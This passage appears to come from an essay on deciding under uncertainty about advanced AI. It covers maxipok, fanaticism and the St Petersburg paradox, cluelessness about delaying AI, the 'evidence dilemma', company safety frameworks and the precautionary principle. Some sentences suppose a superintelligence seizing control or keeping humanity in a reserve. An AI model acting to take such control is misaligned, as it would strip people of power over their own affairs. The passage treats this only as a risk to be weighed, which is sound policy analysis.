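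The second part would hardly matter if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested this may be roughly true, because good civilisations might keep improving until they reach the best track. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. A dictator with permanent control of the world could create a society of almost any quality, and might know what was right without caring. The futures in this debate also seem to vary by degrees. There are many arrangements between a humanity that runs its own affairs and one that machines keep in a pleasant reserve, and in these people have some power but less than they would like. Maxipok requires drawing a line somewhere among these arrangements and treating all those on the good side as equal.

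### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

A weakness of expected value is that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can decide the result. Suppose someone tells the government that building now has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a civilisation worth a trillion points, and that waiting would lose this chance. The claim adds 1,000 points to the value of building, which outweighs everything else in the example. If somebody else made the same claim about waiting, the decision would depend on which tiny probability was larger, and nobody could estimate either.

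Philosophers call it fanaticism to base a decision on such sums alone. In an old puzzle, the St Petersburg paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, because the probability halves whenever the prize doubles. The expected prize is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would sell their house to play once.

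*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses one answer, that value has an upper limit. If no future could be worth more than 1,000 points, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best one would add only a millionth of a point. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. Intuitively, people should not give up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of extinction, however good the better one would be. But if value has a limit, another billion happy people would add almost nothing to a civilisation already near it, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that every life counts equally.

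Phillips-Robins offers more practical advice for government agencies. When a policy depends on a very low probability of a very large loss, officials should calculate the costs and benefits, but they should be wary of relying only on the numbers and should also justify the policy in words.

None of this is a good reason to dismiss the risk from AI. Many published estimates are between 1% and 10%, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely in any given year. The problem is more serious for claims about what one donor or researcher can achieve. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion has done something important only if the future is extremely valuable, so the case for their work depends on numbers like the 4.1 billion galaxies that probes might reach.

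### When nobody knows which choice is better

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the problem that almost anything a person does has unforeseeable effects. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive their children, and one of the resulting descendants may become a tyrant. Stewart mentions a similar case, in which someone saves a child from drowning in the Danube and the child grows up to commit atrocities. Greaves doesn't find these cases very troubling, because refusing to help is just as likely to produce a tyrant, so people can set such effects aside.

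She worries more about cases where there are real reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Stewart asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions, and it might do both. It could also both lower and raise the risk itself, since a delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but also gives less careful developers time to catch up. Computer chips might pile up during the pause and make later progress more sudden. Suppose a delay could do anything from lowering the chance of a good future by 10 percentage points to raising it by 30. Looking for a choice that holds up under every estimate then gives no answer, and any single probability would be close to a guess.

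Uncertainty about the effects of delay is a better reason to redesign the delay than to build now, since the effects of building are equally unclear. If the main worry is that a rival would overtake, a treaty that covers all the leading developers and lets inspectors check their data centres would remove much of it. Limits on new chips would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities less likely. Each change weakens a reason to think delay might do harm, so people may become confident that delay would help even if they can't predict the distant future.

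### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments already face a practical version of this problem. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts review the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it is also risky. Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026 capabilities outpacing safeguards* adds that the technology has moved on by the time researchers have gathered and processed the evidence.

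A government can wait for more evidence either by holding off on regulation, which in the example lets companies build now, or by delaying superintelligence while researchers study it. Sunstein notes that official guidance for American regulators once allowed them to put off a decision until they had better data, but warned that delay has costs too. He adds that regulators usually can't calculate those costs, because they lack the information they are waiting for.

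Waiting for evidence before regulating makes sense only if the evidence can arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. Evidence about AI's effect on jobs arrives gradually as companies adopt it, so governments can respond along the way. But proof that a superintelligence would seize control might not come until it did.

One way to handle the dilemma is to agree in advance which findings will lead to which precautions. AI companies' safety frameworks work roughly like this, and Dear Hueman reports that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it has those abilities.

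Tests for these abilities are often inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

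These decisions partly reverse the burden of proof, because the safeguards apply until the company can show that a model doesn't need them. Environmental campaigners and scientists asked for something similar in the Wingspread statement of 1998, one of the best-known versions of the precautionary principle. This approach works well for safeguards against biological weapons because Gardiner's conditions nearly hold. A company gives up little by adding filters and better security, and the attack they might prevent could kill many people.

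The same standard is much harder to apply to superintelligence. The precaution that matches the danger is to avoid building it, which would mean a company giving up the product it hopes to sell. No test could rule out extinction, so a company that took the standard literally could never go ahead. A usable threshold would have to specify how small the remaining risk must be and what benefits could justify it. If companies set that threshold themselves, they will decide how much risk is acceptable and also profit from taking it, while everyone else shares the danger.
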